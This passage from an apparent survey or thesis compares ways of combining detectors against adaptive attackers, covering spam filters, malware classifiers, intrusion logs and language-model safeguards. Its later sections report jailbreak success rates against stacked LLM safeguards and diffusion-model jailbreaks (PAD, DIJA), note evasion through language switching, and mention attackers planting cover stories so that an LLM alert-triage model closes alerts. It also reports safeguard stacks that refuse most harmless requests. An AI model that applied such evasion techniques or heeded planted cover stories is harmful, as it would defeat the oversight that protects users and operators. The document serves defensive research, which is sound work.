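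When sensors send measurements instead of yes-or-no reports, a few extreme values can do more harm than many false reports. The thesis gives an example of 20 sensors that average their readings to reach a decision. If the true average is −2.5 and two hostile sensors each add 27 to their readings, the average rises by 2.7 and becomes positive, and the network reports a signal that isn't there. The defence is to discard readings beyond a limit, which is a hard gate on each reading. An attacker who knows the limit can send readings just inside it, and tightening the limit starts to exclude honest readings. In several of the cases solved in the thesis, neither the attacker nor the designer has a single best choice, and both do best by choosing at random among several.

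## Experiments with spam, malware and intrusion logs

Spammers compose the whole message that a filter checks, and malware writers control almost every byte of their programs, so few of the signals available to a detector are as hard to forge as a fingerprint. Researchers in this area have therefore mostly counted how many features an attacker must change, or tested whether the changes that evade one detector also evade another.

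### How many features a spammer must change

A group at the University of Cagliari worked on this between 2008 and 2010, using SpamAssassin as the test case. *Multiple Classifier Systems for Adversarial Classification Tasks* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2009) defined a detector's hardness of evasion as the smallest number of features an attacker must change to get an attack through, averaged over all attacks. An attack that already passes counts as zero. Unlike Lowd and Meek's minimal cost, the measure treats all features as equally hard to change, because the group thought the real differences in difficulty were too hard to estimate.

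They compared two designs that use the same on-off features. One is a single weighted score. The other divides the features among several smaller weighted scores, each with its own threshold, and blocks a message if any score reaches its threshold. This is an any-alarm rule whose gates are weighted scores. A spammer has to bring every score that reached its threshold back below it. If each group held only one feature, the design would be the plain any-alarm rule that the intrusion detection system Snort used at the time. Adding the small scores together would have achieved nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

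The group used 75,419 e-mails, two-thirds of them spam, that one mail server received between April and July 2007. They trained SpamAssassin's word classifier on the first 10,000, set the weights of 549 tests using the next 10,000, and measured the results on the rest. The word classifier was by far the strongest signal. For the single score, the group represented it as nine on-off tests. For the split design, they made it a separate detector and divided the other tests at random.

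| Design | False positive rate | Detection rate | Features to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weighted score | 0.61% | 96.4% | 1.37 |
| Any of three scores | 0.62% | 94.8% | 3.01 |
| Any of ten scores | 0.97% | 94.3% | 3.25 |

The first two rows have almost the same false positive rate, so comparing them is fair. Splitting the score in three let through 5.2% of unaltered spam instead of 3.6%, but a spammer then had to change three features on average to evade the filter, up from between one and two. Using ten scores blocked more legitimate mail and made the filter only slightly harder to evade than using three.

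A second experiment measured how much spam gets through as the spammer makes more changes. Biggio, Fumera and Roli reported in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems* (2009) that with one change per message, the single score missed about 70% of spam and the split designs missed between 35% and 45%. The split designs had a slightly higher false positive rate here, which the group accepted as a trade-off. The group simulated the changes by switching test results from 1 to 0, without rewriting any messages. They assumed that a spammer could do the same with any test, although some tests may respond to a link or a phrase that the spam needs.

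#### Why splitting the score helped

Biggio and colleagues reported the same ranking from a theoretical model in which 300 independent features each fire on 25% of attacks and 15% of legitimate messages. The binomial formulas don't seem to support this ranking once the false positive rates are matched. A single score that blocks when 61 features fire has a false positive rate of about 0.8%. An average attack sets off 75 features, so the attacker has to switch off about 15 of them. Three scores of 100 features each need a threshold of 26 to keep their combined false positive rate near 0.9%. An average attack sets off 25 features in each group, just short of the threshold, and the attacker has to switch off about 5 in all. The split design also detects only 83% of attacks in this model, compared with 97% for the single score.

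When features are equally useful and independent, the single score is both more accurate and harder to evade. SpamAssassin's tests don't meet those conditions. A typical spam message set off about six of them, and some tests were far more informative than others. An average of 1.37 changes suggests that most spam in the experiment was caught because of one or two heavily weighted tests, so a spammer who dealt with those could evade the filter. In the split design, the heavy tests didn't decide the outcome alone, because other groups of tests could still flag a message without them.

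### Spreading the weight

If concentrated weights are the problem, a designer can keep the single score and try to spread the weights more evenly. Suppose a message triggers ten tests worth 8 points in total, and the filter blocks at 5. If each test is worth 0.8, the spammer must avoid triggering four of them to lower the score to 4.8. If one test is worth 4 points and the other nine share the remaining 4, avoiding that one test is enough.

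Ordinary training tends to produce the second kind of score, because it rewards whichever tests separated past spam best. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems under attack*, took up the argument that a classifier should not lean too heavily on the importance of features in the training data, since attackers can change it. They tried two standard techniques on several linear spam classifiers to see whether they would even out the weights:

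- Bagging trains many classifiers, each on a different random sample of the messages, and averages them.
- The random subspace method trains each classifier on a random selection of the features. Classifiers that never see the strongest test have to make do with weaker ones, so the averaged weights should come out more even.

An average of linear classifiers is still one weighted score, so neither technique gives any signal a veto. The group concluded only that its spam experiments gave some hints that such ensembles could be useful against an attacker, a much weaker claim than it had made for the split design.

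In 2008, Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed adding some randomness to the decision rule to keep it secret from spammers, in *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*. If a filter picks one of several sets of weights for each message, a spammer who trims his message to just below one threshold may still fail under another. He can respond by trimming the message further. Against spam that does not adapt, a random rule can do no better than the best fixed rule, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

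#### Adding new tests

Developers of spam filters usually respond to a new trick by adding a test for it. Biggio and colleagues simulated this by adding SpamAssassin's 619 usable tests in six batches, with the threshold fixed at 5 points. Their simulated spammer gained either 1 or 5 units from a delivered message and lost one unit for every point he removed from its score, so he changed a message only if the loss was smaller than the gain. After each new batch, he first used the changes that had worked best against the old version of the filter, and then adapted to the new one.

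In the later rounds, the old changes left the spammer worse off than if he had sent his messages unaltered, because the new tests caught most of the spam that had evaded the previous version of the filter. Adapting again helped him, but by less as tests accumulated, because each test that fires adds points while the threshold stays at 5. A message that scores 9 takes 4 units to get through, and one that scores 11 takes 6, which is more than delivery is worth even at the higher value.

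New tests add points to legitimate mail too, and the experiment did not hold the false positive rate constant. The group credited the filter for correct decisions and counted a blocked legitimate message as ten times as bad as a delivered spam. By that measure, the filter improved with every batch but one when spammers sent their messages unaltered. A designer who raised the threshold to protect legitimate mail would lose part of that gain.

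### Good words and padded programs

In all these experiments the spammer removes suspicious features. He can also keep them and add innocent ones, which researchers call a good-word attack. A statistical word classifier adds up evidence from each word, and words that are more common in honest mail lower the message's spam score. A word three times as common in honest mail as in spam subtracts log 3, or 1.1. A message that is 6 points over the threshold therefore needs six such words, which the spammer can put below his signature or print in white on white. Lowd and Meek tested this attack in another 2005 paper. Adding 150 words or fewer got half of the previously blocked spam past two kinds of filter, and 30 words were enough when the spammer could send test queries.

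The equivalent for malware is to add material from harmless programs to the end of a file, where it never runs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tried this on MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes, using 1,000 malicious files that it had detected. Appending up to 100 kilobytes of random bytes got none of the files through, and appending bytes from harmless programs got at most 1% through. An attacker with full access to the network, who computed which bytes would lower its score, got 2.6% through with one kilobyte of padding and 16.8% with ten.

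These low figures may make MalConv look better than it is. It separated the malware in this collection from the harmless programs almost perfectly, but when Canale gave it harmless programs built with tools missing from the training data, it sent 30% of them on for further analysis. It had partly learned to recognize the tools used to build a file.

#### What monotone classifiers rule out

A monotone classifier stops every kind of padding, including calculated bytes, because added features cannot lower its score. Incer and colleagues tested such a classifier on Windows programs in 2018 and found that the constraint reduced the detection rate by 13%. Fleshman and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks the same year by forbidding negative weights. They recommended it for malware and spam, where attackers want to pass as harmless and nobody gains from being mistaken for an attacker.

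The constraint does not stop a malware author who encrypts a string that would identify the malware or swaps one instruction for another. Gimenez and colleagues address this weakness through their choice of features, described earlier, and Herzog and colleagues' design addresses the loss of detection.

### Three malware detectors with different inputs

An attacker who rewrites a program to fool one detector may leave the evidence that another one uses. Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples*, tested this with three detectors that have little in common:

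- MalConv reads the raw bytes.
- A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, uses measurements from a standard list called EMBER, such as the frequency of each byte value and the sizes of the program's sections.
- The tool ssdeep cuts a file into chunks, computes a short code for each, and looks for a similar sequence of codes in a database of known files.

The attack software rewrites a program without changing what it does. It can replace an instruction with an equivalent one, such as adding −4 where the original subtracted 4, or move code to a new part of the file and fill the gap with instructions that have no effect. It keeps the changes that bring the target detector closer to misclassifying the program.

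When the attack targeted MalConv, MalConv's detection rate dropped from 80% to 38%, while the random forest's dropped from 77% to 74% and ssdeep's from 100% to 97%. Attacks on the random forest and on ssdeep also mainly lowered the detection rate of the detector they targeted. The ssdeep database contained the original version of every test file, so ssdeep only had to recognise disguised copies of files it knew. It would do much worse on new malware.

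Salman and colleagues then combined the three verdicts. They used the 606 malicious and 101 harmless programs that their software had managed to process for all three targets. They had rewritten the harmless programs as well, pushing those towards a verdict of malicious. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false positive rate:

| Programs | Any-alarm | Majority of three | All-alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
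| Unaltered | 100%, 39.6% | 94.4%, 1.0% | 54.1%, 0% |
| Rewritten to fool MalConv | 98.7%, 95.0% | 76.4%, 63.4% | 23.8%, 6.9% |
| Rewritten to fool the random forest | 99.8%, 96.0% | 94.7%, 20.8% | 53.3%, 2.0% |

The table leaves out the programs rewritten to fool ssdeep because the published figures for them contradict each other. Ssdeep alone flagged all 101 harmless programs in that set, so the any-alarm rule should have flagged them all too, but its reported rate is 47%. The all-alarm rule reportedly detected 48% of the malware, which is impossible if ssdeep detected only 10%, because the rule flags a program only if ssdeep does.

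The any-alarm rule's false positive rates of 95% and 96% apply to harmless programs that somebody has deliberately made to look malicious. A saboteur might do that to discredit a detector, but ordinary software companies have no reason to, so their customers would experience the 39.6% rate for unaltered programs. Most of those false positives come from the random forest, which flagged 36.6% of these 101 programs by itself, compared with 11.6% of a larger set of 1,564.

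A more realistic comparison measures detection on the rewritten malware and false positives on the unaltered harmless programs. Against the attack on MalConv, the any-alarm rule then detects 98.7% of the malware but blocks 39.6% of the harmless programs, while the majority rule detects 76.4% and blocks 1.0%. No mail provider or software company could accept a false positive rate of 39.6%. But the three detectors ran at their default thresholds, and nobody tightened the random forest's so that the any-alarm rule would also block 1% of harmless programs. The experiment therefore can't settle which rule is better at the same false positive rate. It does show that one detector with too many false positives can make an any-alarm rule unusable, while a majority vote still works if the other two detectors are sound.

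#### An attacker who takes on the whole ensemble

Each attack in the experiment targeted a single detector. An attacker who knew about the majority rule would try to fool two, and under the any-alarm rule would need to fool all three. Salman and colleagues expect this to require so many changes that the rewriting becomes noticeable. To check, they trained a classifier to tell rewritten programs from originals. It recognised 99.8% of the rewritten programs aimed at MalConv, with 0.5% false positives, probably because the filler instructions look odd.

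Replacing instructions with equivalent ones, the method used against ssdeep, was much harder to spot. The classifier recognised 71% of these programs and wrongly flagged 30% of the originals. It caught all 20 of the most heavily altered programs but did no better than guessing on the 20 least altered. So heavy rewriting seems to leave traces, though a sample of 20 is small and the attacker was not trying to hide the traces.

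In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) let attackers respond to the ensemble as a whole. They ran 15 attacks and 8 defences on 12 detectors, using five data sets covering network intrusions, Windows malware, encrypted malware traffic and Twitter spam. The ensembles combined decision trees, neural networks or both. An adaptive attacker could combine several attack methods, or work out changes to an input on substitute models and then use them against the ensemble.

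Zhang and colleagues found that combining models does not guarantee robustness and that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble. This fits with Salman and colleagues' results, where the majority rule did well only while two of the three detectors were not under attack. Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to train the detector on a mixture of examples from several attack methods, searching for the mixture that makes it most robust. They report that the detector withstands their adaptive attacks, but nobody else seems to have attacked it yet.

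### Faint signals in a company's logs

In the experiments so far, the attacker disguised a suspicious-looking message or program. An intruder in a company's network may never do anything very suspicious. He logs in at an odd hour, uses a new device and later reads more data than usual, but honest employees do each of these things every day. Adding up evidence should help most in cases like this.

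Canale tested it in a simulated company modelled on published descriptions of Google's systems. The company has 200 employees and 343 devices, which produce about 415,000 log entries a day from 35 sources. Such a company's security team is limited by the number of alerts its analysts can read, so Canale compared most methods by the share of attacks they find before raising ten false alarms a day.

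The best simple way of combining signals was a noisy-OR with an adjustment for rarity. Each employee, device or service has a risk r between 0 and 1. When a signal with weight w arrives, the system updates the risk to

r_new = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Each signal closes a fraction w of the remaining distance to 1. Three signals with weights of 0.35 raise the risk from 0 to 0.35, then 0.58, then 0.73, and the system raises an alert at 0.7. The weight is

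w = s / (1 + f/10),

where s is the score that the detector gave and f is how many times a day its rule fires. A score of 0.9 from a rule that fires once a day has a weight of 0.82, which is enough for an alert by itself. From a rule that fires 90 times a day, the same score has a weight of only 0.09. The rule thus acts as a hard gate for rare, severe signals and as a sum for common, weak ones. It also has no negative terms, so an intruder can't lower his risk by behaving normally for a while, except that the risk halves every six hours.

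#### Three faint anomalies on one account

To represent a careful intruder, Canale put three faint anomalies on the same person or service a few hours apart. The false positives in the table come from the standard version of the simulation:

| Method | Bundles of three detected | False positives a day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures (fixed patterns, each able to raise an alert) | 25% | 4,640 |
| Behaviour baselines (anything unusual for this user or device) | 87% | 317 |
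| Noisy-OR without the rarity adjustment | 66% | 290 |
| Noisy-OR with the rarity adjustment | 70% | 30 |
| Noisy-OR that also passes risk to linked accounts and devices | 88% | 688 |

Fusion with the rarity adjustment caught almost three times as many bundles as the signatures, with less than a hundredth of the false alarms. The anomalies could also be detected one at a time. The behaviour baselines flagged 87% of the bundles, more than the adjusted fusion did, but an analyst would have had to find them among 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the adjusted noisy-OR found 37% of all attacks in this version of the simulation, which included both ordinary attacks and bundles, and the signatures found none.

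Adding up signals was not enough in itself. On the standard simulation, Canale fed the same signals into several combination rules:

| Rule | Attacks found | False positives a day | Found within ten false positives a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR with rarity adjustment | 62% | 30 | 49% |

With false alarms limited to ten a day, the plain sum of the signals did worse than their maximum, which raises an alarm whenever any one signal does. The comparison understates the maximum's performance, because at its threshold it raised only 0.9 false alarms a day. Nearly all the benefit of combining signals came from giving less weight to those that fire all the time.

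Real security teams also discount noisy rules by writing exceptions for harmless activity that keeps setting them off. When Canale added such exceptions, the rules found 52% of attacks within the limit, and fusion of the same improved rules found 63%. Passing risk between linked accounts and devices raised this to 71%. Fusion's lead of 11 to 19 points is useful, but it is far smaller than the gap between fusion and untuned signatures, and it holds mainly for familiar kinds of attack. On ten types of attack that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, detection fell from 85% to 22% for the rules and from 97% to 30% for fusion with links.

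#### The same signal as a gate and as a soft term

One of Canale's experiments used the same signal in both ways. When employees install new software every day, the fact that a program is new says little, and the rarity adjustment discounts it. A malware classifier that scores each new program can fill the gap. Canale either fed its score into the fusion as a soft term or let a confident verdict raise an alert directly, as a hard gate beside the fusion. The table gives the share of attacks with new malicious programs that each arrangement detected, followed by its false positives a day:

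| Harmless software, new programs a day | Fusion without classifier | Classifier as soft term | Classifier as hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds, 300 | 5%, 39 | 93%, 40 | 95%, 41 |
| Familiar kinds, 3,000 | 4%, 39 | 75%, 42 | 95%, 45 |
| Unfamiliar kinds, 300 | 4%, 41 | 61%, 45 | 98%, 99 |
| Unfamiliar kinds, 3,000 | 2%, 42 | 49%, 47 | 98%, 582 |

The gate was clearly better with familiar software, detecting 95% of the attacks with a few more false alarms. But the gate raised up to 582 false alarms a day with harmless software unlike any the classifier had seen in training. The soft term kept this to 47 because the fusion gave less weight to a classifier that kept firing, but the soft term then missed half the attacks. A gate makes sense here only if someone monitors how often it fires and can switch it off.

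#### Did the attackers adapt to the fusion rule?

In the bundle experiment, Canale set in advance how faint the anomalies would be, and the simulated intruders never learned how the fusion worked or changed their behaviour in response. The 70% result was therefore measured against quiet attackers who did not adapt.

An intruder who knew the formula could exploit it in at least two ways. He could wait for the risk to decay, since a risk of 0.6 falls to about 0.04 within a day. Canale advises a separate detector for slow attacks, because lengthening the half-life from one hour to 24 let harmless signals pile up and raised false alarms from about 10 to 120 a day. An intruder could also trigger a rule many times with harmless activity before attacking, so that the system would discount it. Employees did this by accident in the software experiment. With 300 harmless new programs a day, fusion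 without the classifier detected 5% of the attacks, down from 70% with no such programs. Nobody has tested whether an intruder could do the same on purpose without attracting attention.

The adaptive attackers in the study targeted a later stage, where a language model reads the fused alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. They wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, such as a note that the company's site reliability engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. The recommended system limits the damage with a gate in front of the model, which sends every alert with a risk of 0.9 or more straight to an analyst. This gate and a similar shortcut for rare, severe signals sent an analyst 102 of the 127 attacks the system had detected, regardless of how the model classified them.

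The company in these experiments had complete logs and about 35 attacks a day, many more than a real company of 200 people would face. Canale also ran the methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a team of testers had broken into accounts. The methods had only one source of logs to use, rather than several to combine, and the testers' logins looked like the many legitimate first-time logins to a machine. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, only one alert caught any of the testers' activity, and it covered 19 of their 169 recorded actions.

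## Experiments with safeguards for language models

Companies that offer a language model often surround it with several safeguards, expecting one to catch what another misses. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested the same idea on image classifiers, which an attacker can mislead with changes too small for people to notice. The paper combined three published detectors of such altered images, none designed to work with the others, under an any-alarm rule. The attacker knew how all three worked. He had to change an image by 0.11, measured as the distance between the old and new pixel values, to fool the classifier alone. Fooling all three detectors as well required a change of 0.18, which is still invisible.

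In the spam example, each change affected only one signal, so the cost of evading an any-alarm rule was the sum of the costs of lowering each signal. Here, one change often fooled several detectors. Images altered to fool either of the first two detectors also fooled the third in more than 90% of cases, so the third added little. Images altered to fool one of the first two fooled the other only about half the time.

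He and colleagues also attacked a defence whose parts were meant to complement each other. It classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the results differ too much. Its designers had reported an accuracy of 99.74% against attackers who did not adapt. On handwritten digits, the adaptive attacker evaded the defence with every image, using only 23% more distortion than was needed to evade colour reduction alone.

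Later work has confirmed the pattern for language models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that attackers have repeatedly broken defences that looked robust against a fixed set of attacks. They add that security researchers recommend stacking safeguards without having measured, for any pair, whether the two fail on different inputs.

### Seven safeguards around one model

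Alotaibi and Ahmed made that measurement on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. They chose it because it refuses relatively little, since safeguards that never fail can't be compared. They put seven safeguards around it:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts containing a stretch of text that the model considers very improbable.
- A token-anomaly check blocks odd-looking text using a simple statistic, without any model.
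- Two probes estimate from Vicuna's internal activations whether a request is harmful. One uses an early layer of the network and the other a middle layer.
- A guard model, which is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters, checks the request and the answer against a safety policy.
- A priming prompt is a standing instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse harmful requests.
- A perturbation aggregator gives Vicuna four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority, refusing if most of the copies lead to a refusal.

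The stack uses an any-alarm rule, so an attack succeeds only if it passes all seven safeguards. The priming prompt and the aggregator change Vicuna's answer instead of blocking the prompt, so they are not strictly gates. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds for the filter, the anomaly check and the probes so that each one blocks 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

The main attack was an automated search, run with knowledge of which safeguard was in place. It ran three independent times on each of 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A second attack of a different kind made the same number of attempts with about a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted false refusals on the benchmark's 100 harmless requests, which its makers wrote as counterparts to the harmful ones.

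| Safeguard | Attack success, main attack | Attack success, second attack | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
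| All seven | 2% | – | 83% |
| Six, without the guard | 57% | – | 82% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the main attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. Adding all six to the guard brought attack success to 2%, which is within the margin of error of the guard's own result, and raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. The comparison doesn't match the false refusal rates, but matching them wouldn't help the combined safeguards, because loosening them to refuse only 26% of harmless requests could only let more attacks through.

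With no safeguards, Vicuna refuses 8% of the harmless requests. The guard raises that rate by 18 percentage points, and the full stack raises it by 75. Without the guard, the other six safeguards still refuse 82% of the harmless requests and let 57% of attacks succeed.

Ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than this, because the benchmark's harmless requests are designed to resemble harmful ones. The middle-layer probe, for example, had a threshold meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions, but it blocked 26% of these requests. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that test for excessive refusal, the guard refused 35% and the full stack refused 398.

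### Three measures of joint failure

If two safeguards see the same prompts and attacks pass them with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that an attack passes both is

p₁p₂ + φ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)],

where φ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose 70% of attacks pass each safeguard. If the failures are independent, 49% pass both. With a correlation of 0.6, 62% do, and with a correlation of 1 the second safeguard adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three different ways of measuring joint failure, only one of which gives the φ in this formula.

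The first is to attack each safeguard separately and measure whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards in a pair. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard, this correlation ran from 0.49 to 0.65. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, with or without a safeguard, and two runs of the same attack against Vicuna with no safeguard also correlated at 0.62. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this difference in difficulty, the average correlation fell by 71%. The safeguards do not fail independently, but the experiment gives no reason to think that any pair shares a weakness specific to that pair.

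The second measure uses the same prompts for every safeguard, as the formula requires. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their attacks. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the correlation between their failures was exactly 1. The anomaly check blocked 7, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard 786. The perfect correlation shows only that the filter and the early-layer probe did nothing at their chosen thresholds, though it would normally suggest that two detectors check for the same thing. A designer can avoid misreading the correlation by running the same prompts through the model with no safeguard and checking whether the results differ.

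The third measure is the success rate of an attack on the assembled stack, which is what matters to someone deploying it. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared it with an estimate from the separate attacks, which counts a request as answered only if it got past every safeguard individually.

| Stack | Attack success, measured | Estimate from separate attacks | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
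| Six, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Anomaly check and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, and the six-member stack did only about 7 points better (57.3% against 64.7%). The estimate was too optimistic for every stack except the full one, which left almost nothing to measure.

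Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance may explain much of it, however. Two independent attacks on the unprotected model each succeed 74% of the time and agree at 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67% of requests. The estimate would therefore credit two safeguards that do nothing with 7 points of protection, and the gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. An attacker who fails against one safeguard through bad luck may succeed when he tries again.

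The evidence for interactions is stronger in the false refusals, which involve no search and leave little room for luck. When the seven safeguards ran separately, 60% of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. This is below the 81% expected if they refused independently, because their refusals overlap. The assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that every safeguard had let through individually. The priming prompt and the aggregator change what the model receives, and together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. The union bound assumes that each gate makes the same decisions in the stack as it does by itself, so it does not account for this effect.

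### When the attack or the model changes

The second attack got past the guard 19% of the time, although it had far less time to search. The guard contributed very little to the 81% failure rate that Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, because 78% of attempts also failed against the unprotected model. The priming prompt had no effect on the main attack but reduced the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%.

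A designer who had seen only the main attack would keep the guard and drop the priming prompt, while one who had seen only the second attack would do the reverse, much as the two testers with different collections of phishing messages made opposite choices. When different safeguards stop different attacks, as they do here, an any-alarm rule should be worth its extra false alarms. But the comparison with the second attack covers only single safeguards, so it doesn't show how well the guard and the priming prompt would work together. Combined, they would probably refuse at least the 39% of harmless requests that the priming prompt refuses alone.

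The likelihood filter's performance depended even more on the attack. At the same threshold, it blocked every prompt from an older attack and none of the 100 from the main one.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. The main attack succeeded 15% of the time without safeguards, 1% with the guard, and in none of 300 attempts with all seven safeguards. That last result means little, because the full stack also refused all 100 harmless requests, half of which the model refused even without safeguards. The six-member stack let through 6% of attacks, no better than the priming prompt alone, which let through 5%.

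Block rates were misleading on this model. The middle-layer probe blocked 48 of 100 attack prompts, but without a safeguard, the attack had succeeded on only one of the 48 harmful requests behind those prompts.

Both target models are small and date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The experiment also did not cover multi-turn conversations or the safeguards in commercial AI products. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. One of the researchers checked a sample of mostly difficult cases and counted more successful attacks than the grader had. Errors of that size could change the order of the weaker safeguards, but could not account for the difference between 74% and 3%.

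### Four rules for the same three signals

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one way of combining safeguards. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, compared four, using the same signals and the same false positive rate. Most language models write one word after another. A diffusion language model starts with a blank answer of fixed length and fills in the positions over many steps, in any order. At each step it has a probability for every possible word at every open position, and Bach and colleagues derived three signals from these probabilities:

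- The starting balance compares the probability of words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", with that of words typical of compliance, such as "sure", before the model has filled in anything. A high value means that the model recognises the request as harmful.
- The overall drift measures how quickly the model's predictions move away from where they started.
- The balance shift measures how quickly probability moves between refusal words and compliance words early in the process.

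They tested the signals on 920 harmful requests, sent directly or through published attacks, and 450 harmless ones. The next table gives each signal's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack has a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless request. A useless signal scores 0.5, and a score well below that means attacks tend to have lower readings than harmless requests. PAD and DIJA are two of the attacks, and LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B are two of the models.

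| Model and attack | Starting balance | Overall drift | Balance shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, direct request | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Dream-7B, direct request | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Dream-7B, DIJA | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Each attack raises some signals and leaves the others unchanged or lower, and the useful signal differs between models. For PAD on Dream-7B, adding the balance shift to the other two signals raises the combined AUROC from 0.41 to 0.95. On LLaDA-8B, adding it lowers the combined AUROC for PAD only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87.

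The first of the four rules is an any-alarm rule that gives each signal a third of the allowance for false positives. The second takes the maximum of the standardised signals. The third adds the standardised signals with equal weights. The fourth is logistic regression, a standard method that learns the weights of a sum from labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. The table gives detection rates with a limit of 10% on false positives, mostly for the cases where the any-alarm rule did worst:

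| Model and attack | Any-alarm | Maximum | Equal-weight sum | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

The maximum matched or beat the any-alarm rule in every row, by at most 2.5 points. The any-alarm rule blocked only about 9% of harmless requests because its thresholds rely on the union bound, while the maximum blocked the full 10% allowed. Bach and colleagues attribute much of the any-alarm rule's weakness on LLaDA to the union bound, but that can't be the main reason, because the maximum avoids the bound and still detects only 29.5% of PAD attacks. They also give a more likely reason, which is that the highest readings among harmless requests overlap with those among attacks.

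Of the three rules that don't learn their weights, the equal-weight sum came last or tied for last in three of the four rows. This agrees with the theoretical example in which each attack raised only one signal and the any-alarm rule beat the sum, but the difference here is much smaller.

#### When learned weights help

Learned weights roughly doubled detection on LLaDA-8B and did even better, relative to the other rules, on LLaDA-1.5. In the AUROC table, DIJA attacks on LLaDA-8B have a lower starting balance and balance shift than harmless requests, which may explain the advantage of learned weights. The any-alarm rule reacts only to high readings, so it uses two-thirds of its false-positive allowance on these two signals even though the attack produces low readings. Logistic regression can give such signals negative weights and so treat an unusually low reading as evidence of an attack.

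On Dream-7B, the balance shift alone almost separates PAD from harmless requests, and learned weights lowered detection from 91.2% to 78.0%. They also lowered detection of direct requests to LLaDA-8B, from 75.3% to 69.0% with false positives limited to 5%. Direct requests raise the starting balance and DIJA lowers it, so weights that suit one kind of attack can harm detection of the other. Bach and colleagues conclude that learning weights helps when no signal dominates but hurts when one signal already works well alone. They recommend the maximum by default, and learned weights when a designer has labelled attacks to train on.

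A 10% false positive rate is too high for a system that refuses every request it flags. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, only one in 180 flagged requests would be an attack, even with the learned weights on LLaDA-8B. Bach and colleagues suggest passing flagged requests to a slower, more thorough filter, which could handle that many false alarms.

#### Attackers who did not know the rule

None of the attacks in the comparison adapted to the rule in use. In a separate test, Bach and colleagues varied the strength of the existing attacks. The weakest version of PAD evaded the signals on LLaDA-8B, but the model then produced only fragments with no harmful content. Using a mathematical model of the process, they argue that an attack must disturb the signals to work. They leave attacks designed against the detector to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the ranking of the four rules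 would hold against one. Learned weights are the most vulnerable if some of them are negative, because an attacker can use the negative weights to offset an alarm.

The any-alarm rule detected far fewer harmful requests when they were in Chinese and the word lists were still in English. Its detection rate for direct requests to LLaDA-8B fell from 78% to 6%. The model still refused 73% of these requests, but in Chinese, so the starting balance missed the refusals. The other two signals don't respond to direct requests, so they couldn't compensate. With a Chinese word list, the starting balance worked as well as before.

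### A running score with hard triggers

All the systems so far judge one request at a time, but a harmful plan can emerge over a conversation in which no single message is alarming, much as an intruder can spread faint anomalies over several hours. In *HRGuard*, Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) built a safeguard for one such case, in which a user wants an AI assistant's help in manipulating a partner or an online acquaintance. The safeguard combines a weighted score, a running total and hard gates.

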